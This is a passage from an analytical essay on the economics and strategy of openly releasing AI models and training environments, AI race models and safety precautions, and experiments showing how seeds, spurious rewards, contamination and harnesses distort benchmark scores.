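Cloud companies can follow the same logic. Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen models and charges customers for hosting and running them, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. By August 2026, other developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen. But competing cloud companies can host Qwen too, so Alibaba captures only part of the demand it creates. Nvidia's position is stronger because most of those competitors would need to buy chips.

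Sites that host environments can benefit commercially from open release. Prime Intellect's free task collection runs on the company's own paid infrastructure, so each new user is a potential customer. Hugging Face, which hosts OpenEnv environments, has more to offer its visitors when more developers publish in a standard format. Chip makers, cloud companies and hosting sites have also campaigned together for open models. NVIDIA lists Microsoft, IBM, Meta and Hugging Face among more than 200 organisations that have joined its call.

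Habibi's data on language models give the complement strategy some support. Large technology companies, which have more products that an open model could improve, were about 20 percent more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, after allowing for the model's quality. Habibi's theory predicts that as a firm's share of the possible applications grows, its tendency to open a model rises and then falls. A firm with few applications would rather sell access immediately. A firm that owned nearly all of them would gain little from outsiders' work, because its own staff would already be doing most of it. Language models have so many uses that, even for the largest companies, a larger share probably still makes opening more likely.

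These are correlations, and large companies differ from start-ups in other ways, such as being more able to forgo revenue. A firm may also change its release policy. Meta made its Llama models freely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API like those that firms charge for, without publicly downloadable weights.

### Standards and the choice of tasks

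A firm can also gain from openness by setting the standard that others follow. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) gives the example of Meta, which reasoned that "when companies standardize on building with our stack", it can more easily bring their innovations into its own products. The same would be true of a training platform. If outsiders write their environments for a firm's interface, the firm can train on them without paying anyone to convert them. This may be one reason competitors wanted seats on the committee that now runs OpenEnv.

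Whoever writes a popular environment chooses its tasks and decides what earns a reward, which also influences what other developers work on. SWE-bench contains only Python tasks, so a developer who gets better at repairing programs in another language may not see the score rise. More than half of the tasks in Prime Intellect's collection concern software engineering, and a researcher who wants to train an agent to plan hospital shifts will find much less to work with.

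A company could use this influence deliberately by releasing tasks that resemble its own products, so that outside researchers improve the methods it needs, or tasks that its own models already do well. It can't force anyone to adopt them, though. The present emphasis on software could also have arisen without anyone planning it. Public code is easy to turn into environments because it comes with bug reports, fixes and tests, while hospital schedules are private and harder to score.

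### Do free tools entrench large firms?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness can strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Free code does not give other developers the computing power, data and skilled labour they also need, which remain concentrated in a few companies. Those companies also benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements to their software and from a supply of programmers who already know how to use it.

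Bostrom describes a similar mechanism. If everyone has the same code, computing power matters more, and those already rich tend to own it. This could apply to environments too, because training in them is expensive. A laboratory with a large budget can train on every public environment it finds, while a small one may have to pick a few hundred tasks.

A counterargument is that free tools make it easier to enter the race, and Bostrom offers a simple model of this too. Suppose building an AI system requires *k* key ideas, and a researcher finds each idea at a constant rate *r* per year. A lone researcher finds a given idea within *y* years with probability 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*rny*). If *ry* is 0.1, the probabilities are about 9.5 percent for one person and 63 percent for a group of ten, so the group is 6.6 times as likely to find the idea.

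If development is closed and the system needs three ideas, each team must find all three itself, so the group's advantage is 6.6 × 6.6 × 6.6, or about 290 to 1. If two of the ideas are public, the advantage falls to 6.6 to 1, roughly in line with the group's size. Environments can serve as the public ideas. A start-up that downloads working tasks and verifiers doesn't have to succeed at building them before it can try its own training method.

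Whether openness favours large firms therefore depends on what is scarce. Small developers gain most from free environments if a lack of software and ideas is holding them back, but large developers gain more if computing power is the limit. Both can be true for different developers, and only data on actual spending and contracts could show which effect is larger.

In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open models help customers avoid lock-in to one supplier. Xu and colleagues study lock-in with a theoretical model in which a developer sells an AI model to an application company and a rival developer arrives later. The application company learns to use the first AI model well, which makes it reluctant to switch. Openness makes the first AI model easier to use, but some of the published material also makes the rival's easier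 to adopt.

When the application company learns little that is specific to the first model, keeping it as a customer would cost the developer too much, so the developer opens its technology fully and charges a high fee while it can. When this learning is somewhat stronger, the developer restricts openness to stop the customer from leaving. When it is very strong, the customer is likely to stay, so the developer can be more open again and charges a low fee to encourage use. The same firm might therefore open or close its technology as its hold on customers changes.

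This can make compulsory openness backfire. A developer may be charging a low fee to keep its customer. If a law forces that developer to be fully open, the customer will leave whatever the developer does, so the developer raises its fee while the customer is still buying. Xu and colleagues call the resulting loss an "openness trap". It can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models. A common interface such as OpenEnv's should help with that, because a team that learns to build environments for one model can reuse them with another.

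### Openness as a move in a race

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, leave sales out and ask when a developer in a race would choose to open its model. Each developer *i* has a baseline *d*ᵢ, which is the progress it would make if everyone stayed closed. If it opens its model it gains δᵢ, through bug fixes, improvements by outsiders and a better reputation among recruits. Its rivals gain too, since they can study the model and build on it. Let Δᵢⱼ be what rival *j* gains when developer *i* opens. (Some formulas in the paper have these two indices the other way round.)

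Write *a*ᵢ = 1 if developer *i* opens and 0 if it stays closed. Its final position is

*p*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + δᵢ*a*ᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢ*a*ⱼ over all rivals *j*,

and its payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival:

*u*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − max *p*ⱼ, where *j* ranges over the rivals.

A developer therefore benefits from opening if its own gain is larger than the rise in its best rival's position.

In an example with three developers, A, B and C have baselines of 10, 8 and 4. Each gains 1 from opening its platform. If A or B opens, each of its rivals gains 2. If C opens, its rivals gain only 0.3 each, because they are already far ahead.

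| Developer that opens alone | Final positions of A, B and C | Its payoff if all stay closed | Its payoff after opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 10, 6 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 12, 9, 6 | −2 | −3 |
| C | 10.3, 8.3, 5 | −6 | −5.3 |

Only C gains by opening. Once C has opened, A and B still have no reason to follow, because opening would raise their own position by 1 but their best rival's by 2. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer can do better by changing its decision alone.

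C opens because Mladenovic and colleagues assume that its release helps A and B by less than it helps C. C's low baseline does not enter this calculation directly, but it is their reason for the assumption, since they argue that leaders have little to learn from a developer far behind them. This is plausible if C releases a model, because the leaders already have better ones, but a small developer might well have an environment that the leaders lack. If C's release helped each rival by 1.5, C would stay closed too.

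A leader may also want to release something that its nearest rival doesn't need. Suppose A's release helps C by 2 but doesn't help B. The positions become 11, 8 and 6, and A's payoff rises from 2 to 3. This could help explain why DeepMind and OpenAI were willing to release their platforms within two days of each other in 2016. Each already had its own environment, so the other's release probably gave it little.

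Habibi's data on language models are consistent with the general pattern. A model that scored 10 points higher than the best open model, on a 100-point scale, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. But a commercial motive would produce the same pattern, since a better model is also easier to sell.

In the example, the race holds back total progress. The three positions add up to 23.6 in equilibrium and would add up to 33.6 if everyone opened. Mladenovic and colleagues give a condition under which they claim an equilibrium maximises total progress. The example meets this condition but falls 10 short, so the condition cannot be correct as stated. The error does not affect their account of when developers open.

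They also consider partial openness, with *a*ᵢ anywhere between 0 and 1. In the example this changes nothing, because A's loss is proportional to how much it opens. But a real firm can choose which parts to release. It might publish an interface, which attracts contributors and gives rivals little, and keep private the verifiers that took most of the work to build.

The model's results depend on developers caring only about the distance to their best rival. Nvidia, which profits when the whole industry grows, might welcome a release that helped other model developers more than itself. The model also adds up the gains from separate releases as if they were independent. Ten free environments that teach the same skill are surely worth less than ten times as much as one.

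### When a closer race becomes more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016; first published as a technical report in 2013) uses a different model to study safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

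A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have *e* = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005. But it would also add a 1 percent chance of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which cancels out the gain.

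If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams start to take risks. A team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/2, so one with capability 0.5 takes only a quarter of the possible precautions. Because it rarely wins, it rarely suffers from its own recklessness. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe, but one ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because the runner-up would otherwise cut its own precautions and overtake.

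These formulas give the following probabilities of disaster, with some variations on the example.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability up to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, capability up to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, capability up to 2, half the enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |

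Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information made the race more dangerous. If that held in reality, a public benchmark could do harm just by showing developers how close they were to one another. But in these examples, moving from private to public information adds at most 9 percentage points to the risk. Adding three teams or halving the range of capability raises it much more. Bostrom expected shared code to cause changes of both kinds, by letting more developers compete and making them more alike. Sharing could also reduce enmity, which would lower the risk.

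Each of these effects has exceptions. When capabilities are private and differ widely, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds some support for the concern about the number of teams by citing a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry devotes more of its resources to speed.

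The result about information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing for a dangerous military technology when luck also affects who wins. A parameter sets how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 percent of the time if the parameter is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 10. States that learn they are close in capability still cut their precautions, but states that learn they are far apart compete less. The second effect is larger unless small leads are nearly decisive, so public information is safer than private information in most of the modeled races.

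The teams in both of these models choose their precautions once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm moves ahead of safety research. Under some conditions, each firm will hold back as long as it sees the other doing so. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

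In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. Faster detection usually helps, but when the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

These results are less contradictory than they look because they concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing how strong a rival is can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that knowing whether a rival has slowed down can make it safer. A public leaderboard mostly shows how strong rivals are. It lists models that developers have chosen to submit or release, and a laboratory's best internal system may be months ahead of them.

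People do not necessarily behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The data did not support either of the researchers' advance predictions, that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent and that their general attitude to risk would matter.

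In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also seemed more likely to take risks when they were behind, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. If falling behind does make developers reckless, free platforms could make a race safer by helping those behind to keep up. That effect would run counter to the one that concerns Bostrom, in which leaders can no longer pause without losing their lead. However, the players risked only their own winnings, and they might choose differently if a disaster would harm everyone.

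### From AI models to environments

All these theories concern AI models, scientific knowledge or weapons, so applying them to training environments is an inference. Releasing an environment should do less to close the gap between developers than releasing a trained model, because anyone who downloads a model has its abilities at once, while an environment's user still has to supply a model, a training method and a lot of computing power.

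Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued for judging each part of AI development separately. She suggested, among other things, publishing the code for a system's objective but not the code that optimises it, so that the public could check what the system was for. Releasing an environment comes close to this, since it reveals the reward function but not the developer's training program. But standard RL algorithms are public, and anyone with enough computing power can use one to optimise the reward function, so withholding the training program offers less protection than Krakovna's proposal might suggest.

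Bostrom's argument about pausing depends on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. Leading laboratories also train on private environments, some of which they buy exclusively. If those matter more than the public ones, a free platform could bring many followers closer to one another but leave the leader's advantage largely intact, and the leader would keep the time it needs for safety work. If the public environments are nearly as good, the lead shrinks and the leader can't delay as long.

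## Experiments on whether shared benchmarks measure progress

The race models treat a developer's capability as a number that rivals may or may not know. In practice, developers have to estimate capability from benchmark scores, which also depend on factors other than the ability the benchmark is meant to test. To measure the effects of these factors, researchers have kept a benchmark fixed and changed one thing at a time, such as the random seed for a training run, the reward or the harness.

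Brockman and colleagues, who designed Gym, recognized in 2016 that without hidden tasks a researcher could tune an algorithm to the public ones, but they thought running everyone's code on unseen environments would need too much computing. They also warned that "arbitrary amounts of computation can be used to boost final performance", which would turn a comparison of algorithms into a comparison of hardware. They suggested also measuring how quickly an agent learns, for example by counting the episodes it needs to reach 90 percent of a heavily trained agent's score. This makes it harder to win with computing power alone, but it does not stop researchers from tuning algorithms to the public tasks.

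### Random seeds and rival implementations

Every RL training run uses random numbers to set the agent's initial parameters and to make it try new actions, and a number called the seed determines which ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a Gym environment in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. They kept the algorithm (TRPO, a common baseline) and settings the same and changed only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), which researchers would normally take as strong evidence that the groups used different algorithms.

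Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking division shows that this mistake can happen but not how often. Still, researchers routinely drew conclusions from samples of this size. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every deep RL paper they reviewed.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three public programs that implement TRPO. With the same settings, they averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A new method could therefore appear to beat TRPO just because a researcher compared it with the weakest program, perhaps without knowing that the others were better. Design choices within one program also mattered. PPO, for example, scored 2,790 on a hopping task with a small neural network and 61 with a larger one.

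Gym could not prevent this because it standardised the environment but left the agent up to each researcher. Almost a decade later, Towers and colleagues still listed differences between algorithm implementations among the obstacles to comparing results.

Which algorithm performs best can also depend on the environment. Of the four algorithms Henderson and colleagues tested, DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on Swimmer, a task in which a simulated creature moves through a fluid. The Swimmer scores were also hard to interpret because an agent can earn about 130 by curling up and flailing, and three of the four algorithms averaged less than that.

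### How three runs can mislead

Suppose a method's scores across runs follow a bell curve with a true average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of runs score between 80 and 120. One researcher runs it three times and gets 78, 104 and 91, an average of 91. Another runs the same method under a new name and gets 112, 97 and 121, an average of 110, which makes it appear 21 percent better.

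Results like this are common. The difference between two averages of *n* runs each has a standard deviation of

20 × √(2/*n*),

which is 16.3 when *n* is 3. Two identical methods will then differ by at least 10 points 54 percent of the time, and by at least 19 points about a quarter of the time. With 30 runs each, a gap of 10 points or more appears only about 5 percent of the time.

The second researcher could have avoided the mistake by reporting a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true difference in 95 percent of repeated experiments. For these six scores, the interval is about −9 to 47, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

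Tuning makes false improvements more likely. If the old method is known to average 100 and a researcher runs five useless variations three times each, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will average 110 or more.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much luck could change a paper's result on the Atari 100k benchmark. Atari 100k gives an agent two to three hours of practice on each of 26 games and then compares its scores with a person's. Most papers had reported the median score across games from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see how much the results varied.

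When an algorithm was compared with itself, the two median scores could differ by 20 percent even with 100 runs on each side. Detecting a real improvement of 25 percent took about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10 percent took about 100. The paper recommended always reporting a confidence interval and replacing the median with the average of the middle half of the scores, which detects improvements with far fewer runs.

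Some published gains came from a change in scoring. Researchers usually report an agent's score at the end of training, but the published result for an algorithm called CURL was based on the maximum score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored a competing algorithm, DER, the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one. Their own runs strongly supported DER being the better of the two. They also found that one claimed improvement on Procgen, a set of 16 games, had only a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

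More runs would solve much of this, but five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, at the usual length, take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Free access to a benchmark is therefore not enough for a small laboratory to measure its own progress reliably. Agarwal and colleagues published every individual run, so anyone can compare a new method with those five algorithms without training them again.

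### Thirty exam questions

With language models, chance affects the test as well as the training. A model normally picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same trained model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks. One benchmark, AIME'24, contains the 30 problems from a 2024 American competition, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points from one seed to another.

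Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on five computing clusters produced differences of up to 8 points, even though the team averaged over several seeds. Many of the improvements researchers published at the time were no larger than this.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, with ten random seeds for each AIME exam. They included the 2025 exam, which many of the models' developers could not have used while designing their methods.

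| Model | AIME'24 (%) | AIME'25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting point | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| LIMR (RL) | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 (RL) | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting point | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker (imitation of a stronger model) | 30.5 | 26.0 |

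Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant gain. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved by 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but hardly at all on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. A developer who tries many recipes and keeps the one with the best AIME 2024 score will overfit to that exam even without training on its problems.

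The 2025 exam was also harder for these models, which could have hidden some real improvement. Each exam has only 30 problems, which may happen to suit one model better than another, and averaging over seeds doesn't fix that. But DeepScaleR and OpenThinker improved substantially on both exams, so progress was measurable on the newer one. LIMR and Oat-Zero also scored at least 12 points above their starting point on MATH-500, a public benchmark of 500 competition problems. Experiments with deliberately useless rewards soon raised doubts about what gains on MATH-500 meant for this family of models.

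### Rewards from a coin toss

In ordinary RL for mathematics, the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced that rule with progressively worse ones and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
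|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI rarely gained anything from the random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that needed few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

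Qwen models were the usual choice for academic work on reinforcement learning because they were open and good at mathematics, and many teams had tested new rewards on them alone. Without a random-reward run for comparison, a team that saw a 20-point gain could not tell whether its new reward had contributed anything.

Shao and colleagues first looked for an explanation in the model's style of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its working in 65 percent of its answers before training and in more than 90 percent afterwards, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* likewise attributes much of the improvement in these models to greater use of code.

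The numbers support only part of this explanation. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same while the share of answers with code rose to 90 percent, the overall score would have been

0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0 = 57.6 percent,

a gain of about 8 points. Even if every answer had used code, the gain would have been 11.5 points, or about half of what the random rewards produced. The model must also have become more accurate within each style.

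Another part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Using different settings and prompts, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent for the same model on the same 500 problems, 15 points more than Shao and colleagues did. The random-reward run ended at about 71 percent, only about 6 points above that higher baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several RL papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They say that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

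### Testing contamination as the explanation

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5's training data contained the benchmark. The model's developers had trained it on a huge collection of web text, which may have included GitHub repositories with benchmark problems and their solutions. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60 percent of each problem's text and asked it to continue.

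| Benchmark and model | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025), Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The first row is very hard to explain without memorisation, because nobody can reliably guess the exact wording of the rest of a problem, or answer it without seeing the full question. Qwen could do this only with problems published before its release. It completed 20 percent of the AIME 2024 problems exactly and none of those from 2025. LIMR and Oat-Zero, which had improved on the 2024 exam but not the 2025 one, both started from this model.

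Evidence that a model has memorised benchmark answers does not show that random rewards work by bringing those answers out. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers, so that no model could have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding mistakes quickly ruined performance.

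This is good evidence, but the experiment changed other things besides the novelty of the problems. Long arithmetic with decimals is a different skill from competition mathematics, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, which the usual rule does not. New competition problems would make a closer comparison, and Shao and colleagues had used some. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is roughly what we would expect from contamination, although AIME 2025 was also harder.

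A rule in the training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain how random rewards can push a model in a particular direction. GRPO limits how far the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) can usefully move in one update, here to 20 percent either way. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a probability cancel out on average while it stays within these limits. If it drifts outside them, the net push is back toward the allowed range.

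For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects balance. For one with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore make the model more likely to do what it already strongly tended to do.

In the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao's team adopts this clipping bias as its main explanation. Wu and colleagues accept the mechanism but argue that it amplifies memorised answers, whereas Shao's team argues that it amplifies useful habits such as writing code. Both could be true of the same model, and the two effects are hard to separate on MATH-500.

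Follow-up work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines random rewards using training problems that do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and finds that the rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices. But clean training problems don't rule out a contaminated test, and Wu and colleagues found the leak in the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes particular layers inside the models that switch them from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The same thing would happen if the model had really learned something, so the paper assumes part of what it sets out to show.

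A model can make a large gain on a public benchmark even when the training signal has taught it nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced this finding on MATH-500, and it matters more for measurement than the dispute about its cause.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can change a score even more than these training choices can. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an agent into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number needed by people new to the game. A score of 100 percent means the agent completed every level of every game at least as efficiently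 as the human baseline. An agent that finished every level but wasted many moves would score lower, so a score of 70 percent does not mean the agent failed 30 percent of the games.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score depended on a "provider adapter".

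ARC Prize describes both setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report on the previous version of the model. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra received these scores, with total costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

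| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9 percent score. Comparing it with the best standard score, 62.7 percent, mixes two levels of effort. When effort was the same, the adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium.

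These results also complicate the warning from Gym's designers about computation. Higher scores generally took less computation, because a model that retained its reasoning, or reasoned more before each move, needed fewer moves to finish.

OpenAI had already found this effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which held the best verified score in July, at 7.78 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and turned on compression. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

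Unless ARC Prize changed its standard harness in the meantime, most of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came from the model. Sol had scored 7.78 percent on the hidden games, and Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness. Sol's score on the public games was higher, at 13.33 percent, but even tripling it would give only about 40 percent, and Astra did far better with similar help. The headline of Constantin's (2026) article on the September results, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far.

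The standard harness score measures how well a model performs with the same help as every other model, so it is the better basis for comparing developers. The adapter score is closer to what a customer could get from OpenAI's service with its memory features switched on. Neither score measures the model alone. A model trained to rely on stored reasoning is at a disadvantage without it, while a score on a specially adapted harness also reflects the work of the engineers who adapted it. Hochlehnert and colleagues faced a similar but smaller choice about temperature, and recommended finding the best setting for each model and then keeping it fixed across tasks.

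The standard score is also more useful for tracking further progress. It rose from 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapted score could rise only from 99.9 to 100 percent.

Outsiders have built harnesses with even larger effects. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 82 points, to 95.35 percent, without changing the model's parameters. They reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which biases the score upward but cannot account for so large a gain. However, because the games were public, a developer could refine a harness on the same games used to score it.

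### Open tests and hidden tasks

Most of these discoveries depended on material that developers had released. Henderson and colleagues could compare three versions of TRPO because all three were public. If each laboratory had published only its scores, differences between the scores would have looked like differences between methods. Shao and colleagues needed Qwen's weights to retrain it with random rewards, and Wu and colleagues needed the benchmark's text to cut its problems off partway through. Outsiders could not have repeated the retraining with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI has not released its weights. Other errors, such as faulty tasks and gamed leaderboards, are also easier to find when outsiders can inspect the material.

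Public access to MATH-500 also made it easy for its problems to end up in Qwen's training data. This can happen by accident, because a company that collects text from the whole web will pick up popular benchmarks unless it removes them. Wu and colleagues describe complete removal as notoriously difficult.

New problems prevent memorisation only for a while. AIME 2025 was a clean test for models finished before the exam, but it can't be for models trained on web text collected later. A published problem generator, like the one from Wu and colleagues, stays useful for longer because nobody can memorise the answers in advance. But developers can still train on its output, and the experiment with 700 problems showed that doing so raises scores. A high score would then be good evidence of skill at that type of arithmetic but weak evidence of general mathematical ability.

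ARC Prize uses both public and hidden games. Outsiders used the public games to study how much the harness matters, and ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden ones. But when a model runs only on its developer's servers, ARC Prize has to send the hidden games there, and the developer could in principle record them.

The foundation's 2026 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, closed this gap by requiring entrants to submit complete systems that ran without internet access. It also limited hardware and time, which addressed the Gym designers' worry about computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open-weight Qwen model that scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses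 about each game. That score and GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent come from different test conditions, so they don't show which system is better. An offline contest can keep its tasks secret from every developer only if entrants hand over their models' weights, which OpenAI does not do for its leading models.

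## Audits of public benchmarks and leaderboards

Keeping tasks secret does not help if the tests are wrong. Auditors look for such faults by reading the tasks, running solutions of known quality through the verifier, and checking its results by hand. Much of this work concerns SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI published in August 2024. Developers used it as a standard measure of progress in software engineering for 18 months, until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

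### How SWE-bench Verified filled up

OpenAI needed a reliable coding test for its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software engineering skill was a key part of deciding whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously.

The original SWE-bench was a poor basis for that decision. The developers of its Python projects wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not every possible fix, so some tests rejected correct solutions. Some bug reports also left out necessary information, and some tests failed on the wrong operating system or version of Python.

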